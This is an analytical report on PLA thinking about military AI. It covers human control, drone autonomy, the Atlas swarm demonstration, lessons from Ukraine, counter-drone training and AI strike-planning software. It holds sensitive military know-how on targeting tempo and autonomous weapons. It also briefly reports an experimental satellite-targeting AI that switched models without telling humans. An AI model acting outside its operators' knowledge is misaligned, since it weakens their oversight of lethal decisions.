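Li Minghai went further, suggesting that AI might develop self-awareness and make even strategic decisions with no human involved if neural networks (the kind of software behind most modern AI) improved enough. Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces rejected that prospect, arguing that machines cannot surpass human creativity and flexibility, and that people would remain the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare".

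Wang Ronghui's argument depends on a prediction about what machines will never do, and such predictions have often proved wrong. In a 2024 article, Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College gave a better reason for keeping people in charge. An AI model cannot take responsibility for what it does, so its users must understand its limits and establish who is accountable. This would still hold if the model made better decisions than an officer.

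Iida found that most authors wanted humans to have the final say at the higher levels, but that there was no consensus and no agreed term for joint decisions by humans and machines. Newer writing has not clearly settled the question. The air defence officers wrote in 2025 of a system "autonomously closing the kill chain", while other PLA authors of the same period stressed training people to question what AI tells them. These articles do not commit the government to anything, and China's diplomatic position on human control is separate from them.

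### A revolution or a better network?

Chinese authors also disagree about how much AI will change war. Li Shijiang and colleagues at the National Defense University wrote that it would bring a military revolution comparable to those that followed gunpowder and the steam engine. Wang Li, of the state electronics company CETC, saw AI as a continuation of informatization that would change warfare gradually. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering described intelligentized war as a higher stage of informatized war and said that whether it also becomes a revolution depends on how AI develops.

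The two sides overlap more than their language suggests. In January 2020 Yang Wenzhe and Xu Chunlei helped write two articles for the PLA's newspaper, one on what intelligentized war would leave unchanged and another, a week later, on what it would change. The disagreement is mostly about the form of war, meaning its weapons, organisation and methods. Few of these writers suggest war will stop being a violent contest between human communities with political aims.

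The answer affects what the PLA should buy first. If AI starts a new era, a latecomer can catch up by skipping part of the old one. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then head of the CMC's science and technology commission, called military intelligentization a rare strategic opportunity of this kind. If AI mainly improves an informatized force, the PLA needs working networks and compatible equipment before it can benefit much. Liu also said that intelligentization should build on the existing mechanized and informatized base, which suggests he did not expect to skip much. The ship example's dependence on data links supports the second view, at least for the next few years.

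### Do faster decisions win?

The case for speed is strongest when targets move, time is short and the right response is clear. A force that strikes before the enemy can relocate will hit more of its targets, and an enemy who must keep reacting has less time to plan. But speed matters only relative to the opponent, so the advantage may cancel out if both sides use AI. The PLA could also gain a speed advantage by slowing the enemy down, as system destruction warfare proposes, without speeding up its own decisions.

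Faster targeting also produces more mistakes. If one identification in 20 is wrong, again an invented figure, a staff that handles ten targets an hour makes one error every two hours. Software that handles 200 an hour with the same accuracy makes ten errors an hour, and an officer who has to approve each target gets 18 seconds to do it. To make only one error every two hours, the software would have to be wrong just once in 400 identifications. How much the extra errors matter depends on what is hit. A force with plenty of cheap drones can waste some on decoys, but a single missile that hits a ferry or a neutral warship could change the course of the war.

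Errors by AI may also be harder to notice and contain. Units that use the same model can all make the same mistake at once, while human analysts are more likely to differ. Wang and colleagues cite PLA authors who warn about too little real combat data, hallucinations (false statements that an AI model presents as fact) and mistakes so unlike human ones that users don't suspect them. Others warn of "information cocoons", in which officers see only the explanations that the software offers. Zeng and Li wrote in 2024 that AI might change the fog of war without removing it, since an enemy could feed the system false signals and images. If the deception worked, a faster force would act on it sooner.

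Slow supply may delay a strike even when the decision behind it is correct. Choosing the next target in a second is of little use if the launcher has to wait a day for more missiles. Tang Xueqin and colleagues, at a PLA logistics university, called the speed of supply a critical bottleneck for rapid strikes over a large area.

There is little evidence that AI already speeds up the PLA's OODA loop. Wang and colleagues found reports of units using AI in logistics and training, but only conceptual discussion of using it to make the loop faster. The PLA may keep such results secret. An article in the PLA's newspaper, summarised in Chinascope's *Theoretical, Strategic, and Operational Foundations of Intelligentized Warfare*, calls for military theory to develop through practical testing and repeated refinement.

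Past wars offer limited support for the PLA's ideas. The coalitions that defeated Iraq and Yugoslavia were much stronger than their opponents, so their success does not show that faster decisions would beat an equal. Even with far superior technology, NATO needed 78 days of bombing to make Yugoslavia give in. In Ukraine, people still steer most drones by hand and few drones coordinate with each other, as Wang and colleagues point out, so that war has not tested the PLA's ideas about swarms either.

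The greatest gap in the theory is escalation. Wang and colleagues found that PLA authors paid little attention to it. Strikes that cut an enemy's commanders off from their forces may also prevent them from ordering a ceasefire or recognising an offer of one. A nuclear-armed enemy that loses sight of the battlefield might also fear an attack on its nuclear forces. Its leaders would then need more time to find out what was happening, but a strategy built on speed is designed to deny them that time.

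## Which unmanned weapons does the PLA have, and how much do they do alone?

The PLA regularly flies large reconnaissance drones, trains with armed ones and has begun testing a stealth drone at sea. It has also displayed many unmanned aircraft, vessels and ground vehicles whose status is uncertain. In almost every case, the public evidence is consistent with the machine steering itself while a person decides what it attacks. The Atlas drone swarm may be an exception, but the evidence is mainly a film from the state broadcaster CCTV.

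The PLA does not publish an inventory of its drones, and Chinese reports rarely give a military drone's range or the number in service. A drone that has been displayed or tested may not be in regular use. A company can show a drone at an arms fair years before the PLA buys any, and the PLA may never buy it.

### From remote control to an autonomous weapon

Autonomy is easiest to judge one task at a time, because a drone that can land by itself may still depend on its crew for every decision about weapons. Under remote control, a person steers the machine and picks its targets. With automatic flight, the machine follows a route, holds formation and avoids collisions, while people handle the weapons. With target lock, a person picks a target and the drone follows and hits it, even if the radio link fails. With target proposal, software searches sensor data and suggests targets, and a person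 approves or rejects each one. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without that approval.

The only difference between a system that proposes targets and an autonomous weapon can be whether a person must press a button to approve the attack, and film of drones in flight will not show this. The distinction also depends on what the person approves. If an officer orders a swarm to destroy any launcher it finds in a valley, and it attacks one that nobody has seen, the software selected that target within the area the officer chose. A software update or a new order could move the same aircraft from one level of autonomy to another.

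### Large drones

The PLA names its drones by their main job, using GJ for attack and WZ for unmanned reconnaissance. The best-known attack drone is the GJ-11, a stealth aircraft with no tail. According to Global Times' *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability* (2026), a commentator on CCTV gave preliminary, unofficial estimates that it weighs more than 10 tonnes at take-off and has a wingspan equal to or greater than that of some light fighters. The commentator thought it could carry laser-guided bombs, anti-ship weapons and loitering munitions, which are small drones that circle and then dive onto a target. Loitering munitions would let the GJ-11 attack an air defence radar from too far away for the radar to detect it.

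The same commentator said that the GJ-11 had hit a target with its first shot in training and was therefore capable of combat. A hit shows that the aircraft can find a target and release a working weapon, but it is poor evidence of how the GJ-11 would fare against an enemy that shoots back or jams its communications.

The navy's version, the GJ-21, took off from and landed on the amphibious assault ship *Sichuan* in late October 2026. This was an advance, because landing on a moving ship is among the hardest things a fixed-wing aircraft does, but the navy is still some way from having a squadron that can fly from the ship every day, even in bad weather.

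The Wing Loong family is older and much more conventional. The state aircraft maker AVIC builds these slow drones with long, straight wings so they can stay in the air for many hours. The Wing Loong I, which the PLA calls the GJ-1, weighs about 1.1 tonnes at take-off and carries about 200 kg of weapons. The Wing Loong II, or GJ-2, weighs 4.2 tonnes and carries about 480 kg. The GJ-3A, which first appeared in an Army Day film in August 2026, looks like a larger relative. A Chinese magazine editor told Global Times that it probably weighs more than 6 tonnes, carries over 2 tonnes and can fight other aircraft as well as attack the ground. Foreign buyers have flown Wing Loongs in combat, including in Libya, while China's stealth drones have no known combat use. But Libya's air defences were weak, and a large, slow drone would be an easy target for modern ones.

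| Aircraft | Role | Reported size and performance | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GJ-11 | stealth attack and reconnaissance | over 10 tonnes (estimate) | weapons training |
| GJ-21 | the same, from ships | similar shape to the GJ-11 | ship trials |
| GJ-1 and GJ-2 | attack and reconnaissance | 1.1 and 4.2 tonnes | in service, exported as Wing Loong I and II |
| GJ-3A | attack and reconnaissance | over 6 tonnes, payload over 2 tonnes (estimates) | in PLA use, numbers unknown |
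| WZ-7 | high-altitude reconnaissance | 14 m long, 22.8 m wingspan, up to 20,000 m altitude | in service, flies patrols |
| WZ-8 | fast reconnaissance | rocket engine, Mach 2 at 20,000 m | in the PLA's fleet, extent of use unclear |
| WZ-10 | locating enemy radars | no figures | in service |

The reconnaissance drones may matter more to an intelligent military system than the armed ones, because missiles launched far from the front rely on other forces to find their targets. CCTV has shown a WZ-7 patrolling over Scarborough Shoal, which China and the Philippines both claim. People's Daily Online's *敵に勝利するための鍵を握る変数！* (2026) relays another CCTV report that drones give the Rocket Force a new source of target data and support the army's long-range fire. It also mentions an air force officer in southern China who was trying to move drone units from single missions to supporting the whole force.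 The report gives no example of a missile hitting a target that a drone had found.

Chinese experts are more cautious about drones that would fight alongside crewed fighters. Song Zhongping, a military commentator, told Global Times that a crewed aircraft could direct drones to scout or attack farther ahead. A true unmanned wingman would need very advanced AI to keep up with a fighter in air combat, and Song said such aircraft were still in development.

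### The 2025 parade, and systems at sea and on land

China displayed separate groups of unmanned air, sea and land systems at a parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, held for the 80th anniversary of the end of the Second World War. The air group included attack drones, stealth aircraft that resembled unmanned fighters or wingmen, and helicopters for use on ships. The GJ-21 also made its public debut at the parade. The sea group had surface vessels, minelaying equipment and large unmanned submarines, one of which, the AJX002, looked about 18 to 20 metres long. The land group had small vehicles for scouting and assault, clearing mines and explosives, and supporting infantry squads.

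Trucks carried the submarines and many of the aircraft past the stands. Viewers could estimate their size from photographs, but could learn nothing about their endurance or software, or how many the PLA had ordered.

Any unmanned submarine needs some autonomy because radio waves hardly penetrate seawater. It has to navigate by itself for long stretches and can report only by surfacing, raising an antenna or using slow acoustic signals. The AJX002 therefore almost certainly navigates by itself, but that does not mean it would pick its own targets. Operators on shore could program a route and a place to lay mines before it left.

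Other evidence on Chinese sea drones is thin. *China's Unconventional Naval Warfare Capabilities are Evolving* (The Maritime Executive) includes a picture of a suspected Chinese drone captured in the Philippines. *Chinese coastguard proposes turning South China Sea isles into robotic fortress* (The Star, 2026) covers a paper that recommended using drones in the air, on the water and underwater to defend islands against swarms. This is a proposal, and the coastguard is not part of the PLA, though it answers to the CMC.

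Chinese ships will also have to defend themselves against such craft. After the United States used sea drones to strike an Iranian submarine base in 2026, experts quoted in *What can China learn from the US sea drone strike* (Wei, 2026) stressed that fast boats that sit low in the water are hard to detect with conventional systems.

The PLA has used ground robots in exercises. A photograph in Militarnyi's *CSIS* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, shows Chinese soldiers with robot dogs in July 2025. The soldiers could be steering the dogs with a hand controller, as users of commercial robot dogs often do, and nothing in the picture suggests that the dogs can choose targets.

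### Zhuhai, December 2026

China's largest arms show opened in the southern city of Zhuhai on 7 December 2026. It had a separate zone for unmanned systems and the PLA ground force's first indoor exhibition area, according to China Military's commentary *Airshow China* (2026), which also describes a shift from single weapons towards linked systems. China Military's *Digital and Intelligent Military Equipment Takes Spotlight at Airshow China 2026* (2026) reports that the weaponry hall alone had more than 460 items. Over 30 percent of them, roughly 140, were new or upgraded, but this count does not separate unmanned systems from other weapons, or new designs from upgrades.

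A large state drone maker brought full-size examples of two aircraft, the CH-7 and the CH-9, to the Zhuhai airshow. Zhao (2026), in *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show*, describes the CH-7 as a high-altitude aircraft for intense combat and the CH-9 as a multi-purpose drone for medium to high altitudes. Zhao also notes that the show is a chance to see export models in particular, so it partly reflects what China hopes to sell. Deng (2026), in *China's CH drone family showcases new frontiers at Airshow China 2026*, adds solar-powered aircraft meant to stay up for days or months and two low-cost drones designed for mass production. The low-cost drones are probably more relevant to a long war than the CH-7, since they cost less to replace.

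Two air force stealth drones stood outside without published names. One had been in the 2025 parade and the other was new to the public. Liang (2026), in *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention*, lists online guesses about their roles, including wingmen, reconnaissance aircraft and targets for air defence practice. Because these guesses differ so widely, it would be premature to count either aircraft as a new combat capability.

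Smaller drones raise similar doubts. AVIC's Yunying-25 takes off vertically, fits in a pickup truck and can launch less than five minutes after its container is opened, according to the defence publisher Janes. Ten of them flew together in a televised New Year gala in February 2026, but their paths could have been planned in advance, which isn't possible in an attack on a moving enemy. Janes also noted that footage of the drone with ships did not show it operating from a moving ship.

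### How the Atlas swarm works

Atlas consists of three kinds of vehicle: a launcher called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. The launcher carries the logo of CETC, the state electronics company, and first appeared at Zhuhai in November 2024. On 25 March 2026 CCTV broadcast what it called the first demonstration of the whole process. CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) describes the demonstration in English.

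Each launcher holds 48 fixed-wing drones and releases one every three seconds to keep them from colliding. The last drone would leave two minutes and 21 seconds after the first. At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, the first would by then be almost 4 km away, so the early drones have to circle or fly slowly while the others catch up. The crew can choose the launch order, and might send scouts first, then drones that jam enemy radars and radios, and finally the attackers.

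In the air, the drones exchange information and adjust their positions in real time. According to CCTV, the software holds dense formations of nearly 100 drones and corrects for gusts of wind. A drone can keep its distance from its neighbours with fairly simple rules if it has their positions, so this kind of coordination doesn't require it to interpret the battle.

Dividing up targets is harder. CETC describes "dynamic task allocation" in its swarms, meaning that the software can reassign tasks as conditions change, but neither CETC nor CCTV has explained the method. Suppose drone 1 is 2 km from target A and 3 km from target B, while drone 2 is 3 km from A and 7 km from B. If drone 1 takes the nearer target, drone 2 has to fly 7 km to B. If drone 1 goes to B instead, both drones fly 3 km and the attack ends much sooner. With dozens of drones and targets, there are an enormous number of possible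 pairings, and the software must find a good set quickly. It must also detect when a drone has crashed and give its target to another.

For the demonstration, the crew placed three similar-looking targets on a test range. According to CCTV, the system scouted the area, picked out the command vehicle among the three, opened the launcher and sent out a swarm of drones, which locked onto the vehicle in flight and struck it. An engineer says in the film that the swarm had "autonomously identified" the vehicle and would next carry out "an autonomous strike".

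Army Recognition's *China's New Atlas Drone Swarm System Demonstrates How Algorithm-Driven Warfare Becomes Operational* argues that seeing the whole sequence is more meaningful than seeing the vehicles on an exhibition stand. That is fair, because many weapons fail in the transitions between finding a target, launching and striking. But CCTV's film leaves out most of what a buyer would want to know, including how many attempts the engineers made and whether there was any jamming or the targets tried to hide. The engineers may also have trained the software on pictures of those same three targets.

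It is also unclear whether anyone approved the attack. The engineer announces the strike before it happens, and the film shows an operator at work, so a person may well have given the order after the software identified the target. In that case, Atlas would be a system that proposes targets. If the software could attack without an order, Atlas would be an autonomous weapon. The commentary uses the word "autonomous", but it was written for television and is not enough evidence to tell which it was.

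CCTV's figures are a stronger hint that the PLA is moving toward more autonomy. One operator can control up to 96 drones, the load of two launchers. If each drone had a separate target and the operator spent ten seconds checking each one, the checks would take 16 minutes, longer than many mobile targets stay in place. One person could still approve every target if most of the drones were scouts or jammers, or if many attacked the same target. In a mass attack on scattered targets, though, the operator would have to approve targets in groups or let the software choose them.

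### CETC's five tests of a useful swarm

In September 2026 an article by CETC's own research institute warned that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat. The article proposed five tests and assessed China's progress on each. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) summarises it.

| Test | What CETC considers working | What CETC considers unfinished |
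|---|---|---|
| Survivability | swarms of identical drones reorganise after losses, interference or broken links | mixed swarms of air, ground and sea drones under heavy jamming |
| Awareness | drones combine their data to sort targets, detect camouflage and fix positions | spotting small targets in cluttered surroundings |
| Planning and decisions | large swarms change formation, plan routes and reassign tasks | new tactics, and adapting to an enemy that reacts |
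| Carrying out missions | fast launch, and a full sequence from scouting to damage assessment | working with ground and sea drones and with other services |
| Learning | software improves through repeated trial and error against opponents | learning by itself during operations |

CETC wants to sell swarms, so it has reason to exaggerate the claims in the middle column, for which Liang's article gives no test results. The weaknesses it admits are more believable, and they are serious because jamming, clutter and an enemy that reacts are normal in war. By CETC's own assessment, China can fly a large group of identical drones through a planned attack but cannot yet rely on a mixed group to fight an opponent who adapts.

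The article says China is speeding up the move from small demonstrations to large-scale use. It does not say how many swarm systems the PLA has bought, and the Atlas film does not show the system with an operational unit.

### Where each system stands

The table gives the highest level of autonomy that public evidence supports for each system. The PLA may have gone further in secret, and some of the displayed machines may do less than they appear to.

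| System | Step the evidence supports | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Wing Loong family | automatic flight, with a crew choosing targets | long service and use by foreign buyers |
| GJ-11 and GJ-21 | automatic flight, probably | CCTV film and commentary |
| WZ reconnaissance drones | automatic flight, no known weapons | CCTV film and reports of patrols |
| Unnamed stealth drones | none established | parade and arms show only |
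| Yunying-25 | automatic flight in formation | televised public flight |
| AJX002 submarine | automatic travel, by inference | physics of underwater radio |
| Robot dogs | remote control, probably | a photograph |
| Atlas | target proposal, possibly autonomous attack | one CCTV film and its narration |

Target lock is probably common, although it is not listed as the highest step for any weapon. Guided missiles have long used it, and drone makers can now add it with a camera and a small computer. In the Atlas film, a drone locks onto its target in the last seconds of flight, but the more important claim is that software had already picked out the command vehicle.

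### What the PLA takes from Ukraine

Since the PLA has not fought a major war for decades, it studies how others use drones. *Learning Without Bleeding*, a CSIS study by Lee and Bondar (2026), measured how quickly lessons from Ukraine reach the PLA. Lee and Bondar read more than 90 Chinese texts from 45 publications, dated between July 2022 and August 2026, and followed five developments: attacks by unmanned boats, small drones piloted through a fibre-optic cable, drones that intercept other drones, surprise raids on distant airfields, and the organisation of drone units. For each, they compared when it first appeared in combat, when Chinese analysts first wrote about it, and when related PLA training or equipment became public.

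Chinese analysts usually described a new tactic within four months. Changes in training, equipment or organisation tended to follow after a year or more, according to *Китай штудирует украинский конфликт как учебник* (Dominguez, 2026), a translated newspaper report on the study. The quickest response followed Ukraine's attack on bomber bases on 1 June 2025 with drones launched from inside Russia. Four and a half months later, a PLA brigade practised defending against a drone attack in an exercise with over 20 drone operators. The slowest response was at sea, where the navy's first known exercise against unmanned boats took place in August 2025, 35 months after a Ukrainian sea drone washed up near Sevastopol. In April 2026, frigates from the Eastern Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan, fired live weapons at unmanned boats.

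The link between a battle and an exercise is partly guesswork. CCTV's report on the brigade didn't mention Ukraine, and the PLA could have planned the exercise before the raid. Secret training may have begun much earlier than the public dates. The general pattern is still plausible, because writing an article about a new weapon takes far less effort than buying equipment and retraining units.

Lee and Bondar found that many Chinese writers studied the war from the viewpoint of the side under attack. Designers of air and harbour defences treated Ukraine's raids as previews of what an enemy might do to China, and defensive lessons were the fastest to be built into new equipment. The PLA is also studying how drones can support an offensive. China Brief's *Autonomous Battlefield* reports that the PLA uses drones heavily in simulated landings on Taiwan. On 30 September 2026 the PLA's Army Engineering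 University opened a department for unmanned and intelligent engineering, which should help officers learn new lessons in ordinary courses.

According to Bloj (2026), in *Quelles sont les leçons de la guerre en Ukraine*, the PLA sees the war in Ukraine as a "transitional phase" before the large-scale use of AI and swarms, not as a model of the wars it expects. That may be right, but an army waiting for intelligent swarms could neglect the cheap, hand-flown drones that have done enormous damage in Ukraine. Some writers in the PLA's newspaper have also concluded from the war that drone warfare moves too fast for China's chain of command, as DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports.

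### Training infantry against drones

*从被动隐蔽到主动反制，反无人机训练成为步兵“必修课”* (Gan and Pan, 2026), a story in the PLA's newspaper, describes how a drone exposed a mountain infantry battalion during an exercise. The battalion, part of the 75th Group Army in southern China, was moving through forest to seize a position when the drone approached. The commander told the soldiers to scatter and hide under the trees, but the drone's thermal camera, which detects body heat, showed them clearly despite their camouflage clothing. The drone sent their position to the opposing artillery, and the battalion suffered so many simulated casualties that it failed its mission.

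The brigade then made counter-drone training compulsory for all its infantry. Every squad had to learn to watch for drones, give warning and shoot at them, and each battalion got a room with flight simulators. Officers had to take part too. One battalion's political instructor failed the first test because he could not handle the anti-drone gun properly, but passed a later one after practising.

This story follows a pattern common in the PLA press, from a failure to a lesson to a success. In a later exercise, a soldier tries to jam a group of drones, but they keep coming. Another soldier hits the lead drone, and the squad breaks up the attack. The failure is the more useful part, since the PLA has little reason to invent it. The success depended on how the opposing drones behaved. A swarm that can reorganise after losses, as CETC says its own can, should not break up when it loses a leader.

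Heavier weapons belong to specialised units. CCTV showed a brigade of the same group army using lasers and microwaves against a drone swarm at very low altitude, then interceptor drones, then anti-aircraft guns (Feng, 2026, *China's state television airs rare footage of PLA anti-drone laser, microwave equipment*). The lasers dazzled the drones' cameras and the microwaves disrupted their electronics. Using several methods makes sense because each has weaknesses. For instance, radio jamming doesn't affect a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable, but a gun can still shoot the drone down.

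Units in at least four of the PLA's five theatre commands, its regional headquarters, have stepped up counter-drone training, according to Yam News' *解放軍至少四大戰區強化反無人機訓練* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a South China Morning Post report. One brigade practised hiding sources of heat and light at night, including the hot parts of rocket launchers. Scouts elsewhere covered themselves with insulating blankets, wet earth and turf. An amphibious company was working with several manufacturers, and some units had put protective cages on their armoured vehicles.

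Dennis Blasko, a former American military attaché in Beijing, saw this as an army-wide effort rather than a trial by a few favoured brigades. But he warned that units experimenting separately could duplicate one another's work and fail to develop common procedures. According to a headline summary in The Star's *How are Chinese infantry units training to survive drone-filled battlefields?* (2026), analysts worry that duplication could slow progress.

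Some duplication is useful at this stage, because nobody yet knows the best way to hide from a thermal camera, and five units trying different methods may find it sooner than one. Duplication becomes wasteful when a brigade has no way to share a good method it has found, or when two brigades that must fight side by side have learned different warning signals. The PLA would need someone to compare the results, write a common manual, and revise it as drones change.

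### What the civilian drone industry adds

China's factories make a large share of the world's small drones and their parts. In a Hudson Institute study of Ukraine's drone war, Kasapoglu says that China dominates in sensors, motors, battery cells and rare-earth elements, and that Ukraine's production still depends heavily on Chinese components. *Chinese Drone Tech Fuels Both Sides of Russia-Ukraine War* (Russia Matters, 2025) reports that Russia uses Chinese drone technology too. In a long war, China could therefore replace lost small drones more easily than an enemy that has to import the parts, and might cut off that enemy's supply.

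Civilian research can also improve military drones. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) emphasises batteries, where China is far ahead. A battery that stores more energy for the same weight lets a drone fly farther or carry a heavier load. The institute also sees progress in data links, protection against false navigation signals, and stealth coatings.

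Turning a camera drone into a weapon, however, requires a warhead that is safe to handle and a radio link that survives jamming. The PLA also has to store the weapon, maintain it and connect it to its networks. Large aircraft such as the GJ-11 need jet engines and airframes that consumer drone companies do not make. CETC complained in its September article that the swarm industry had overlapping projects, too much hype and too few common standards. Drones from different companies cannot work as one swarm if they cannot exchange data.

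A shortage of trained pilots can limit drone attacks more than a shortage of drones. If the PLA had 2,000 pilots who could each fly ten small attack drones a day, they could use only 20,000 drones daily. Doubling production from 20,000 to 40,000 drones a day would not allow more attacks until more pilots were trained. A system like Atlas, in which one operator controls 96 drones, would remove much of that limit if its software could reliably do the missing pilots' work.

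## How does the PLA use AI to find targets and plan operations?

The PLA uses or hopes to use AI to read intelligence, propose targets and plans, and simulate battles for training. The clearest public case of actual use is in planning. In August 2026, state media revealed air force software that ranks targets and divides them among aircraft, and said the air force had already used it for several tasks. The evidence on intelligence work comes mostly from research papers, patent applications and procurement notices, which show what the PLA wants more reliably than what its units have.

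Militaries call this kind of software a decision-support system when it proposes targets, plans or orders and a human commander accepts or rejects them.

### Reading intelligence

Engineers usually train a model to find ships in satellite images by giving it thousands of pictures in which people have marked the ships. The model then draws boxes around likely ships in new images and gives each box a score. The user decides how high a score must be to count as a detection. With a lower threshold, the model finds more ships but also mistakes more rocks and wave crests for ships.

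Chinese researchers have built a system in which a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions, write and reason, controls satellite surveillance and targeting tools. The researchers call it a "brain plus tool army" and report that it shortens analysis, according to *China touts AI 'brain' to speed up satellite targeting* (Kong, 2026). In a port-monitoring experiment, a recognition model failed because other work was occupying the processors it needed. The system diagnosed the fault and switched to another model without human help, according to *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* (The Star, 2026). This keeps the analysis going, but the substitute may make different mistakes, so analysts would need to know about the switch. The system is still a research project, and the team described larger, real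 applications as future work.

*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, looks at generative AI (which produces text or images) in PLA intelligence work. It draws on PLA newspapers, academic papers, patent applications, purchase records and contractors' own publicity.

The PLA's patent applications describe software that writes reports from public sources, processes satellite images and extracts events from text. Event extraction software could, for example, take the ship's name, the port and the date from a local news story about a naval visit and add them to a database, where an analyst might spot a pattern across hundreds of visits. The most ambitious patent application, from a state-owned defence research institute in December 2024, proposes training a military LLM on public sources, agents' reports, intercepted signals, imagery and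 technical intelligence, and using it at every stage of intelligence work.

Haver also judged that the PLA had likely bought generative AI to analyse public sources and to follow foreign science and technology. Haver thinks the PLA is likely using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for intelligence too, but the evidence for this is weaker because it comes from a contractor's claim to have supplied one. Haver warns that companies selling such tools have good reason to exaggerate how well they work.

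PLA researchers have doubts about large language models (LLMs) too. In June 2024 a group from the Academy of Military Sciences and two civilian universities adapted an American LLM for military use and said it could support intelligence analysis and command decisions, but considered existing LLMs too prone to hallucination for direct use on public sources. That February, other researchers at the academy had warned of "catastrophic consequences" if a command system relied on flawed intelligence from ChatGPT-like software. Haver adds that a model built to conform to Party ideology could make analysis less objective, and that its users might not notice because they work under the same ideology.

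After the war in Iran, the PLA's newspaper called AI a "core engine" reshaping warfare, the South China Morning Post reported. The PLA paper urged the military to focus on battlefield awareness, including early warning software that identifies and tracks enemies in real time. Such an article sets out priorities and is weak evidence that units already have the software.

### The strike planner of August 2026

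The air strike software that Semafor reported on 4 August is called 智能规划打击系统, or "intelligent strike planning system". News of it came from the documentary series *Zhisheng* (制胜, roughly "Winning"). According to the portal China.com, the CMC approved the series and its Political Work Department co-produced it. The series began on 30 July, the day Xi spoke to the Politburo, and the episode on the planner aired on 2 August. The South China Morning Post then covered the system in English.

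CCTV said it was needed because modern air force exercises can involve hundreds of targets and dozens of formations. Ten formations can be matched with ten targets, one each, in more than 3.6 million ways, before anyone chooses weapons, routes or times. Planners can find a workable plan without checking every combination, but they have to redo much of it whenever an aircraft drops out or a new radar appears.

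Senior Colonel Deng Jianping, who led the development team, had spent 20 years testing missiles. According to CCTV, the hardest part was understanding the logic of a whole strike, from targets and firepower to getting past air defences and assessing damage. A planning system of this kind would need at least a list of targets, the aircraft and weapons available, and the position of enemy defences. Little has been made public about the inputs, and CCTV did not explain where the data come from or who checks them.

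Reports are clearer about what the software produces. It ranks targets, arranges waves of attack and assigns tasks to formations, according to *解放軍為協調大規模空襲推出新AI 自動排序攻擊目標、分配作戰任務* (彭, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the South China Morning Post's report. *Chiny przyspieszyły najtrudniejszą część wojny* (Łysoń, 2026), a Polish account of the CCTV material, adds that it helps to choose weapons and coordinate the timing.

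The team tested the planner in three stages. In the first virtual test, 15 days before a large exercise, a core module fell short of the standard, and the requirements suddenly doubled. The team then worked for a week with almost no sleep. The final live test took place the day before the exercise, and CCTV showed an operator at a remote console giving the order to fire and a missile hitting its target. In the exercise, the planner supported more than a hundred tactical units, which CCTV said struck at the same time, to the second.

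Like the infantry battalion's failure against a drone, the failed virtual test is the most believable part of its story. The PLA's Chinese-language news site summarises three other stories from the same episode, and two of them also go from failure to success. In one, an officer on a radar aircraft misreads the situation and lets an "enemy" plane pass overhead, then trains hard and catches the next intruder.

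The successes are weaker evidence than they seem. A missile can hit its target even if the attack was poorly planned. Precise timing in an exercise shows that the plan was consistent and that the units followed it, but an enemy might have moved its radars or set out decoys. Łysoń points out that a planner with the wrong position for a radar can quickly produce an excellent plan based on a false assumption. Nobody has published how long the software takes, how often officers correct it, or whether it does better than a human staff. Two weeks was also a short time to repair a core module and find any rare errors the repair might have caused.

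Human commanders make the final decision, according to 彭's summary. Łysoń likewise found no sign that the system can approve a target or authorise the use of weapons. The order to fire in CCTV's film is consistent with this, but it concerned one missile. Approving a plan for hundreds of targets is a separate decision, and the film does not show how closely anyone examined the full plan.

### How planning software chooses

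It is unclear how much of the strike planner is AI in the usual sense. Łysoń notes that it might use machine learning, conventional optimisation, fixed rules, simulation or some mixture. How officers should check it depends on which of these it uses. If fixed rules produce a bad plan, engineers can usually trace it to a wrong rule or input, which is much harder with a model that has learned from examples.

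*面向空中战斗管理的协同任务进程管理方法* (Song, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to plan a large air operation. It begins with the common complaint that plans fail as soon as the fighting starts. The method breaks the mission into tasks for each formation, puts them on a common timeline and detects conflicts between them. An algorithm called NSGA-II then generates many plans, keeps the better ones, and combines and alters them over many rounds.

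The result is a set of plans, none of which can be improved on one goal without getting worse on another. Suppose plan A takes 60 minutes and loses three aircraft, plan B takes 80 minutes and loses one, and plan C takes 90 minutes and loses two. The software can discard C, which is slower than B and loses more aircraft. There is no technical reason to prefer A or B, because the choice depends on whether saving 20 minutes is worth losing two more aircraft. If the designers have built in an answer, the commander may see only one plan and never learn that there was a choice.

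Song and colleagues also wrote software that adjusts the schedule during the mission. They tested it in Mozi, a Chinese wargame program, in four experiments: no disruption, disruption without correction, disruption with correction, and disruption too great to correct. The software kept the mission under control up to a certain amount of disruption. Nothing links this published research to Deng's system, but it suggests what such a planner can do and where it would need help.

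The air force has a much narrower planning tool for its tankers, which tracks the airspace and the fuel levels of nearby aircraft to plan refuelling. Malay Mail (2026) reported that the air force first tried it in training in late 2025, and Kadidal's *PLAAF deploys AI-assisted aerial refuelling system for YY-20 tanker* describes it as deployed on board a tanker. Refuelling is a sensible place to start because the software works mainly with data from friendly aircraft, which gives an enemy fewer chances to deceive it, and a pilot can check its figures against the fuel gauge.

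Other planning tools are further from use. A laboratory at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that answers to the CMC, developed "Aiwu LLM+". According to Defense One (2025), it combines an LLM with data analysis and a virtual assistant to help plan tasks inside command systems.

Wang and colleagues found that sources up to 2025 discussed faster decisions as a concept. The strike planner is the best public sign that the air force has gone beyond that, but without a figure for planning time, it is impossible to tell how much faster the air force has become.

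### Simulating battles

The PLA uses simulation to rehearse plans cheaply and practise against an opponent. Its "War Skull" wargame, whose second version dates from 2020, uses modular strategies that adapt to different adversaries. Defense One doubts that it applies well to real combat, because complex scenarios can produce unexpected behaviour. The PLA also wants LLMs to write detailed training scenarios in a fraction of the time people need, but there is little public evidence of results.

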